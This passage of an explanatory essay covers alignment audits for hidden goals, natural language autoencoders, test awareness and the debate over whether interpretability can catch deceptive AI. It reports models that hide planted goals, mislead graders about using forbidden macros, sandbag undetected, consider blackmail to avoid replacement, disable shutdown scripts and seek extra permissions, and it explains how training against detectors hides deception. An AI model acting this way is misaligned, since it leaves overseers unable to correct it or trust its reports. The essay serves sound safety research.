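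In most of the recorded changes of mind, theorists revised their own theories or their confidence in them. Timaeus stopped worrying about scale, though Ji and colleagues have since given it reason to worry again. Simplex had assumed that activations must form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, but found that its networks learned some processes more compactly with the mathematics of quantum states. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who had the idea of dividing training by λ, seems more concerned about time. A recent post on his forum page launches an organisation called Resolution with the warning that alignment "is not on track" and that superintelligence may be only a few years away.

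## Auditing models for hidden goals

None of these theories yet lets anyone inspect a particular model and find out whether it has a hidden aim. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried a more practical approach by giving a language model a hidden aim and asking teams who knew nothing about it to work out what it was. Such searches are called alignment audits, and Anthropic now does them before releasing a model.

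### A model that pleases its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) turned Olah's 2019 auditing game into an experiment on a language model. The aim they planted in the model concerns reward models, whose scores only approximate what people want and can have biases that a language model learns to exploit.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a later audit of the same kind of model and describes the two stages of its training. In the first stage, the model learned from text that included invented documents about an invented paper, attributed to a research group at the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate,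 but others could hurt people, such as an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

The other five preferences are the main reason to call the result a goal. Training never rewarded the model for acting on them, so a model that had only picked up 47 habits would not be expected to show them. Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on preferences outside the rewarded set. It had apparently learned the more general goal of doing whatever it had read that reward models rate highly.

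This falls short of deceptive alignment. The researchers trained the model both to have the aim and to conceal it, whereas in the 2019 argument the model conceals its aim for its own reasons.

### What the four teams could see

Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that might lead the model to reveal the aim. One prompting method asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because that message may include information the model has learned to leave out of its replies.

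The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Later experiments suggest that the data mattered a lot. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that took on the same challenge with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and succeeded 42% of the time. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, such agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. They worry that the SAE had worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. An auditor who notices an odd latent can look up the passages that activate it most. In this case some of those passages revealed the answer, but there may be no such passages for a goal that nobody planted.

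Hubinger and Olah, the two men from the 2019 exchange, are among the co-authors, as are Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, who study the internals of Anthropic's models. The 2019 case for audits had excluded deceptive models, but the model audited six years later had at least learned to keep a secret.

### Which tools find hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

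An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the target's activations.

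Interpretability tools helped the agent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On these models, the agent averaged 46.9% across five interpretability tools, compared with 40.2% using conversation alone. But on models that had received the stronger training against confession, the same tools made the agent do slightly worse.

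Interpretability tools helped considerably in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Using conversation alone, the agent uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it found latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about those topics, and succeeded in 8 runs. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't look inside the model.

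In another case, the SAE found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE showed latents for competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. It makes interpretability harder to judge, since a better investigator might get more out of the same SAE. The researchers also had to filter the SAE's output in several steps before the agent could use it.

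### Turning activations into text

SAEs are hard for auditors to use partly because someone has to work out what each latent means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's dictionary with a description in English.

An NLA consists of two language models, both based on the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives one activation, **h**, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If **ĥ** is its attempt, training minimises the average of

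‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by trial and error. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

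Text can get a good score without being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs gradually began producing gibberish while their scores improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both halves on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also checked whether the two halves were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

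Editing a description can also change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot, using Claude Opus 4.6. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The couplet's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Because an edit containing "mouse" might simply make that word more likely, they also tried an edit that didn't name the desired output. A user asked for an odd number, while the model's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the setup is fragile, and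 the original behaviour doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but this doesn't help them check claims about what the model was doing.

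Other researchers have since tested how far to trust the descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true accounts of activations with false ones. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. But it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, where chance is 50%. The proposed explanation is that training rewards descriptions for distinguishing one activation from another, which they can do while getting important facts wrong.

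More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes training the verbaliser to describe the whole range of activations that fit a description, which slowed the growth in errors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims by other means and let NLAs read several layers at once. It also found that extended training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks.

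The model with the fondness for chocolate provided a more direct test of NLAs as auditing tools. This time the researchers trained both the NLA and a competing SAE on generic text without the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent with the NLA and no access to the training data found the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights already held information from the invented documents, and the same would be true in an audit of a real model.

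### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something in language models that plays a role similar to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that most brain processes run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether a model has experiences.

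Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They average these tables over many positions in a thousand texts to get one table, *J*, for each layer. To read an activation **h**, they compute *J***h** and pass it through the model's usual output step, which turns it into a ranked list of words.

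Averaging removes effects that depend on one text. If a nudge in some direction raises the score of "fake" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three texts, the average is 0.2, and the lens links that direction to the word. If the changes are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, the average is zero.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at once, and the researchers call the space of these small combinations the J-space. Anthropic says when its researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

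This result bears on the 2019 argument, in which a deceptive model reasons about its own training. If such difficult reasoning has to pass through the J-space, some trace of it should be readable there. The lens did show suggestive words in two models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited biases in reward models, and words including "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code. However, the lens recognises only concepts that correspond to a single token, and even its inventors consider it incomplete. It is also unclear whether every harmful tendency needs complex reasoning, since a model does a lot outside the J-space.

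### Test awareness in system cards

Hubinger and colleagues had warned that a model might distinguish tests from real use. Developers now look for signs of this inside their models and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that suppressing internal representations related to test awareness made the model misbehave somewhat more on some tests.

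Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to measure test awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description at each one, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was 16% on an evaluation that checks whether the model will take destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real programming problems), and below 1% in ordinary use by the public.

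These percentages depend heavily on the method. If each description had a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that such mistakes are much rarer. The researchers also tried to change the model's awareness of testing directly by adding or subtracting an activation pattern associated with it, and the measured rate rose or fell as expected. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

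In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the pattern reversed, and the model mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the NLA detected it. The randomly sampled tokens had mostly missed the relevant passage, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, and don't take 20% to mean that the model sees a 20% chance of being in a test.

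Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during alignment tests. When they removed these representations, the model showed some malicious tendencies that it otherwise had not. A model's good behaviour on a test can therefore depend partly on recognising that it is being tested, which makes a test that finds no misbehaviour harder to interpret.

Anthropic's audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found behavior closer to deception. During training, the model was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its visible output didn't explain the line, but the NLA described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

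OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra relies instead on behavioural tests and on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor, because its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so undetected. OpenAI concluded that these results show the need for auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". The overview reports no measurements of Astra's activations. In the full system card, OpenAI says that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations show about behaviour outside tests.

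### From planted goals to unplanned ones

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the goals planted in their benchmark may have been unusually easy to find. They point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a goal that arises by itself might be spread more widely. Their results also varied so much between training methods that nobody can say which of the 56 models, if any, resembles a dangerous one.

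Auditors of planted goals have other advantages. They know there is something to find, and sometimes where to look. The NLA that revealed the chocolate-lover's aim was applied to a layer where earlier work had already located a representation of reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. A grader who knows the planted goal can also recognise a correct answer. If an agent succeeds in 12% to 15% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 72% to 80% chance that at least one of ten will succeed, and the grader can pick it out. With an unplanned goal, the auditor would have ten reports and no known goal to check them against.

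Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, removed some of these advantages. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit, and Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, correctly judged all five models within the two hours he was given. The automated agent alone would have caught only one saboteur, because its summaries buried the clear evidence from a few transcripts under thousands of others. The audit was behavioural, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. They conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage them.

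Auditors have responded to this objection in two ways. They have made planted goals more realistic, by varying how models acquire them and by withholding the training data, and they have found problems that nobody planted. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In these cases the NLA's descriptions referred to the language well before the model used it, sometimes before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, then searched the data and found such examples.

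Another unplanned case shows why such findings need checking. A rigged calculator told Opus 4.6 that the answer to a sum was 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, which might have alarmed an auditor who read only them. But these references appeared only when the model gave its answer, and an attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out the sum before using the tool. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

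These cases are evidence that the tools can find things nobody planted. But a language mix-up isn't a goal, and the model had no reason to hide it. The evidence is weakest for the conclusion a developer would most like to draw, that a model has no hidden goal because an audit found none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal nobody planted, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit catches half of such goals, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it catches half of planted goals but only a tenth of unplanned ones, the chance falls only to about 9%. Nobody has measured how often audits catch unplanned goals. Anthropic itself calls the chocolate-loving model a toy and interprets the results cautiously.

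### Who contributed what to the audits

Theory-first researchers had supplied the problem of a model that hides its aim, and Hubinger had proposed automating the auditor's work in 2021. Experimenters supplied the tools and the know-how to train a model with a secret. By 2025 these contributions were hard to assign to separate groups. Hubinger also worked on the saboteur test and on NLAs, and Anthropic's Alignment Science and Interpretability teams jointly produced *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The two traditions had exchanged a whole procedure, which newcomers can now learn without belonging to either. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original version of NLAs while in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and several *AuditBench* researchers came through the same programme.

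These experiments and the 2019 paper use the same terms differently. In the experiments, a "hidden objective" is one the researchers wrote down and can check, while in the 2019 paper it is one that training produced by accident and that the model protects. "Test awareness" also differs. The 2019 argument depends on the model knowing it is in training, whereas the NLA measurements count a transcript as aware if one description out of 50 mentions a test. On SWE-bench Verified, some of those descriptions only named the benchmark.

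Subhash Kantamneni, who had helped to show that SAEs added little to simpler probes, later became one of the three lead authors on NLAs. He seems to have changed tools in response to evidence. In 2022, Hubinger still considered deceptive models the harder case. He has since helped to audit models trained to conceal an aim, but we can't infer from this whether he now thinks the harder case is within reach.

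## The dispute over whether interpretability can catch a deceptive model

While some researchers built audits, others argued, mostly in public essays and the comments below them, about whether anyone could ever reliably catch a deceptive model by inspecting its internals. The main participants gave their reasons, and some also said what they used to believe, so this case is the most direct test of whether theorists and experimenters came to agree.

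### The argument for looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that training may unintentionally give a model a tendency to deceive, and that talking to the model is a poor way to find out. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but shouldn't be relied on. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment.

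Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, restated the reasoning behind such hopes in order to criticise it. With Amodei's view of the timing added, it has three premises:

1. A capable deceptive model can produce whatever outputs would reassure people, so its behaviour doesn't distinguish it from an honest model.
2. It is much harder for the model to fake its internal processing.
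3. Researchers can learn to read that processing reliably before very powerful models arrive.

If all three are true, interpretability is a realistic way to detect deception reliably. Some people call it the only way. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, at first thought Amodei was making this stronger claim. He later reread the essay, corrected his post and apologised.

Amodei's dates make the premise about timing look doubtful. In April 2025 he bet strongly that the scan would exist within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the scan takes five years and such AI arrives in 2027, developers will have to manage without the scan for about three years. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use some of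 that time to work on interpretability. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A tool could meet that goal and still miss deception, which is probably one of the hardest problems to detect.

Amodei also wanted the scan as a way to test the case for expecting deceptive AI. That case rested on what he called vague theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others "laughably unconvincing". He sympathised with both reactions. If researchers could catch a model in the middle of a deceitful thought, they would have evidence that might settle the matter between the two camps.

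A researcher who works on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to subvert them, commented on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. The researcher doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that the model was deceptive. Lorentz trusted the electron measurements even when they contradicted his theory, but few people outside interpretability have reason to trust its instruments that much.

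### Why detecting a bad plan might not help

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a numbered list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky agrees with Amodei that behaviour is unreliable evidence, because a model that understands its situation can choose its outputs to deceive people. He thinks researchers have no idea what goes on inside large models. He also expects a powerful AI's concepts to be so alien that people could not understand them even if they could see them.

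In his most distinctive argument, Yudkowsky assumes that interpretability works. If researchers inspected a model of medium strength and discovered that it was planning to kill people, they would know not to run it, but they wouldn't know how to build a stronger model without such plans. Other developers would carry on. In his example, DeepMind refuses to run the system, and Facebook's AI researchers destroy the world two years later.

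Yudkowsky argues that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Suppose, for example, that training could produce 1,000 different models, of which 100 are deceptive, and a tool flags 90 of those 100 and none of the honest ones. If developers discard every flagged model, 10 of the remaining 910 are deceptive, or about 1%. If they instead retrain the flagged models until the tool no longer flags them, half might become honest while the other half stay deceptive in ways the tool can't detect. Then 55 of the 1,000 would be deceptive, or 5.5%, and the tool would flag none of them.

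Discarding flagged models is Olah's mulligan, and it works fairly well on these numbers. Retraining them resembles his proposal to include what the tools reveal in the training score, and it does much worse. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies more strongly to retraining flagged models than to discarding them. But a developer who has spent a lot of money on a model will be tempted to retrain it.

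Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide to interpretability methods, explains how a model could escape such a detector without intending to. Suppose a probe detects a concept by the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35) in a tiny model's activations, and training penalises activations that point that way. If the concept still helps the model predict text or get rewards by cheating, training can keep the concept and avoid the penalty by storing it in another direction.

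The same guide describes a case in which researchers could see a fault but the obvious repair failed. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to gain extra permissions on the computer where it was running. Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder and found active features for security risks and unsafe code. When they suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive. It had apparently been using them to recognise that an action was risky and hold back. The researchers had found relevant features but misjudged their effect. This is a milder difficulty than the one Yudkowsky describes, but it supports his claim that finding a fault doesn't provide a way to fix it.

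Yudkowsky's claim that somebody else will build the dangerous system is about politics, and interpretability could make that outcome less likely. If developers could show rivals and governments convincing evidence that a model was planning to kill people, the rivals might stop too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the political problem to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, partly because AI is grown rather than crafted. Amodei quotes Olah saying almost the same thing about AI, but concludes that people should hurry to understand it.

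### Simpler methods and complex systems

Some sceptics thought interpretability was a poor use of resources whether or not it could work in principle. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique that rejects most of the 20 ways Nanda had listed in which interpretability might reduce risk. Segerie thought other methods would probably do better at nearly anything people hoped to do with interpretability, especially countering deceptive alignment, the main reason people gave for the work. He said he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers could dispute them point by point. Nanda was among those he thanked for feedback.

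*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott, compares language models to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. Because a language model consists of countless weak connections, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can explain it from the bottom up. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is under a kilobyte. An explanation would therefore have to compress the model about a billionfold, and it would lose the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

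This argument is stronger against some goals than others. An auditor may need only one clear piece of evidence to show that a model is hiding something, not a summary of the whole model. But to conclude that the model is hiding nothing, the auditor needs some reason to believe that nothing was left out, so the lost unusual cases matter a great deal.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review a decade of disappointing methods and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Their list includes a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset, and a months-long analysis of Chinchilla whose results held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. It ends with the DeepMind team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. But the list also includes saliency maps, which Olah had wanted to distinguish from his own methods,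 and their failure is weak evidence about the prospects of circuits.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an academic reply to such criticism, lists practical benefits. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new interpretability method to find an image classifier that outperformed all earlier ones, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for another kind of language model. These examples counter the claim that interpretability has achieved nothing, but they don't show that it can catch a deceptive model. An alignment researcher might also worry that these advances made AI more capable.

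In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott still support studying a model's internals, but they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. They point out that removing whole layers often leaves a model's behaviour largely intact, so the overall organisation may matter more than individual parts. However, researchers lack confirmed examples from which to find a pattern for honesty, just as they do for a probe for deceptive intent.

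### Nanda's change of mind

By May 2025, Nanda no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, or that it was the only one. He suggests defining "highly reliable" as perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect current lines of research to reach that standard for superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability.

He objects mainly that people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard but forget to hold interpretability to the same one. Interpretability has problems even when a model makes no effort to hide. Superposition makes features hard to separate, the best tools still have errors that nobody can explain, and no one has a list of a model's true thoughts to check the results against. Researchers who find no trace of deception may have missed it, and they don't know whether they would need to understand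 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule it out.

A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed a way around the last problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new one using only the parts they understood. One reply was that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of the small parts they describe. Another was that an apparently understood part can carry extra information, such as in the exact strength of a feature, so the new model might contain more than its builders knew.

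Other commenters defended examining a model's internals. One returned to the first premise and argued that where behavioural tests can't separate a safe model from a dangerous one, evidence from the internals is necessary, even if it's unreliable. Another suspected that behavioural methods work better in experiments than they would in practice. Companies train their products to come across as friendly assistants much harder than researchers train their experimental models, so a product's outputs may reveal less than its activations do. Nanda accepted this in principle and said he was interested in behavioural methods that could still work after such training.

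He recommends combining many imperfect defences. Developers can read a model's chain of thought, edit it so that the model believes it has already concluded it isn't being tested, question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps. Interpretability helps most if it fails in different cases from the other methods. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of deceptive acts, and a probe on the activations misses 50%. If their failures are independent, 10% of deceptive acts escape both, but if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, the figure stays at 20%.

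Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast. He thinks large numbers of AI systems might do interpretability research before superintelligence arrives, and he can't predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would discover. He also argues that safeguards for earlier, less capable systems are worth having even if they later fail.

### Similar doubts from different premises

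By mid-2025, mechanistic interpretability's best-known teacher, Nanda, and the best-known theorist of AI doom both doubted that interpretability would make superintelligence safe. Both find it exceptionally hard to reason about how a system much smarter than they are might evade their plans, but their other reasons differed considerably.

| | Is behaviour enough to expose a deceptive model? | Can people learn to read models reliably? | What is a detected bad thought worth? |
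|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | They can't now, and alien concepts may prevent it | A delay, and no method for building a safe model |
| Amodei | No | Probably, within five to ten years | A diagnosis that can guide training |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | They don't discuss it | Not from the bottom up, but broader patterns may be readable | A pattern to strengthen or suppress |
| Nanda | Not reliably | Probably not with current methods | One layer of defence among several |

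If someone invented a tool that read a model's plans correctly 99.9% of the time, even when the model was trying to hide them, Nanda would have to revise his view substantially, because his doubts concern errors and the difficulty of checking results. Hendrycks and Hiscott would also have to revise their view. Yudkowsky could keep most of his conclusion, because it never relied on the tool being inaccurate. He would still say that the tool's users didn't know how to build a safe model, and that training a model against the tool would ruin the tool.

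The two sides agree only in part, because they would respond so differently to the same evidence. Their agreement is still useful for now, because it means neither would support deploying a superintelligence just because a scan found nothing wrong with it. Nanda even lists not creating superintelligence as one of three remaining options, along with relying on earlier AI systems to find better methods and going ahead without fully reliable safeguards. MIRI has chosen the first, while Nanda leaves all three open and concentrates on improving the odds.

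### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turned this outlook into a research method. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because it was disappointed by progress towards that aim, including its own, and because its tools worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Models had also become more interesting to study, because they now recognised tests and exploited flaws in how people graded them.

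The team asks researchers to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task they can test today to track progress towards it. For example, the goal might be to identify hidden aims in future systems, and the proxy task to find one that other researchers have planted. Success at a good proxy task would convince the team that it had come closer to the goal. The team says it learned little from six months of making sparse autoencoders more accurate, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant in practice.

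Its main example is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. Interpretability researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations during the tests. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

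The subtracted difference might have included something related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness. In that case the intervention would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to uncover. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but lists it as something to check.

The team also asks researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one of its own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's chain of thought, without needing to examine its activations, and found that Gemini was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. But in follow-up work by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

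A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully. Yudkowsky raised a deeper version of this problem in MIRI's 2022 essay. He thinks a system first seriously considers overthrowing its makers when it expects to succeed, and that corrections learned from imitations of this situation in weaker systems would fail in a superintelligence. If he is right, no proxy task available today tracks the goal that matters most. DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current models, so it expects work on the most advanced models available now to remain relevant.

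Yudkowsky and DeepMind's team nonetheless both complain that the field is bad at judging its own progress. Yudkowsky wrote that it couldn't recognise real progress if any occurred, and the team says that researchers, itself included, easily fool themselves. The team proposes a test that the research could fail, though Yudkowsky would presumably question what passing it proves.

### Defences of curiosity and full understanding

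The first commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected impact. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to, especially before they had developed them, and that researchers who consider only work that will produce results within ten years may miss the most important discoveries. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though it says its own members disagree about how many. But it thinks most researchers already prefer such work, so one more person will usually do more good on a practical problem. It advises anyone who explores freely to stop after about two weeks and look for a way to test what they have found.

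Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, is less strict. It experiments with a puzzling behaviour until it has an explanation, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet project began when someone wondered what would happen if the model believed real people were using it. A related project spent a month or two on the vague question of what an AI assistant's personality consists of, and only later produced testable claims. DeepMind's team admires this work but thinks it depends on unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

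Judging interpretability by proxy tasks could also produce the worst of both approaches. Researchers who study a model's internals need extra time and computing power, and their methods then have to compete with ones that don't. If only the winning methods continue, the field will keep whatever improves a score and may lose work that explained something. For instance, a natural language autoencoder can help an auditing agent even though nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence. DeepMind's team partly answers this concern by arguing that a prediction can serve as a proxy task. Its members had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If they are right, removing that direction will make the model comply, and anyone can test that prediction.

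Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended full understanding the same week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information and may mislead, while a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it's about to stop working.

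Gao argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and see whether the model still performs well, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures he can think of. He therefore favors working through gradually stricter measures, since methods still have plenty of room to improve even on the weaker ones.

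As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's work with a well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team now explains behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter test. However, the team had to train new models with very few connections to do this, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models. He also hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

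A critic in the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what "full understanding" meant. If it meant holding every detail of a large model in mind, no person could do it. If it meant being able to answer any particular question, given enough time, a person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make the answer wrong. If good but fallible arguments were enough, the critic saw no reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The critic still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue.

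Another commenter used Yudkowsky's point about detectors to defend Gao. The commenter argued that pragmatic methods are limited because they often find a signal of misbehaviour and then optimize against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. With a deeper understanding, researchers might correct the cause instead. Yudkowsky had used the same premise as a reason not to expect rescue from interpretability at all.

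### The evidence of 2026

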